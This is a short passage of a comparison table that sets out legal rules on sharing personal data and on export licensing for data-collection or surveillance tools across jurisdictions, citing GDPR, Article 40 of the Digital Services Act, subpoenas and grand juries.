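| Sharing | GDPR requires a legal basis for passing on personal data; Article 40 of the Digital Services Act sets terms for researchers' access to platform data | Courts can review subpoenas for anonymous users, but grand juries have wide powers | Researchers may generally publish collection code that contains no personal data |
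| Export | Licence for listed products, and for some others if the authorities warn of repression | Licence for listed products and some restricted buyers | Published code is largely exempt, and an agency that writes its own tool needs no export licence |
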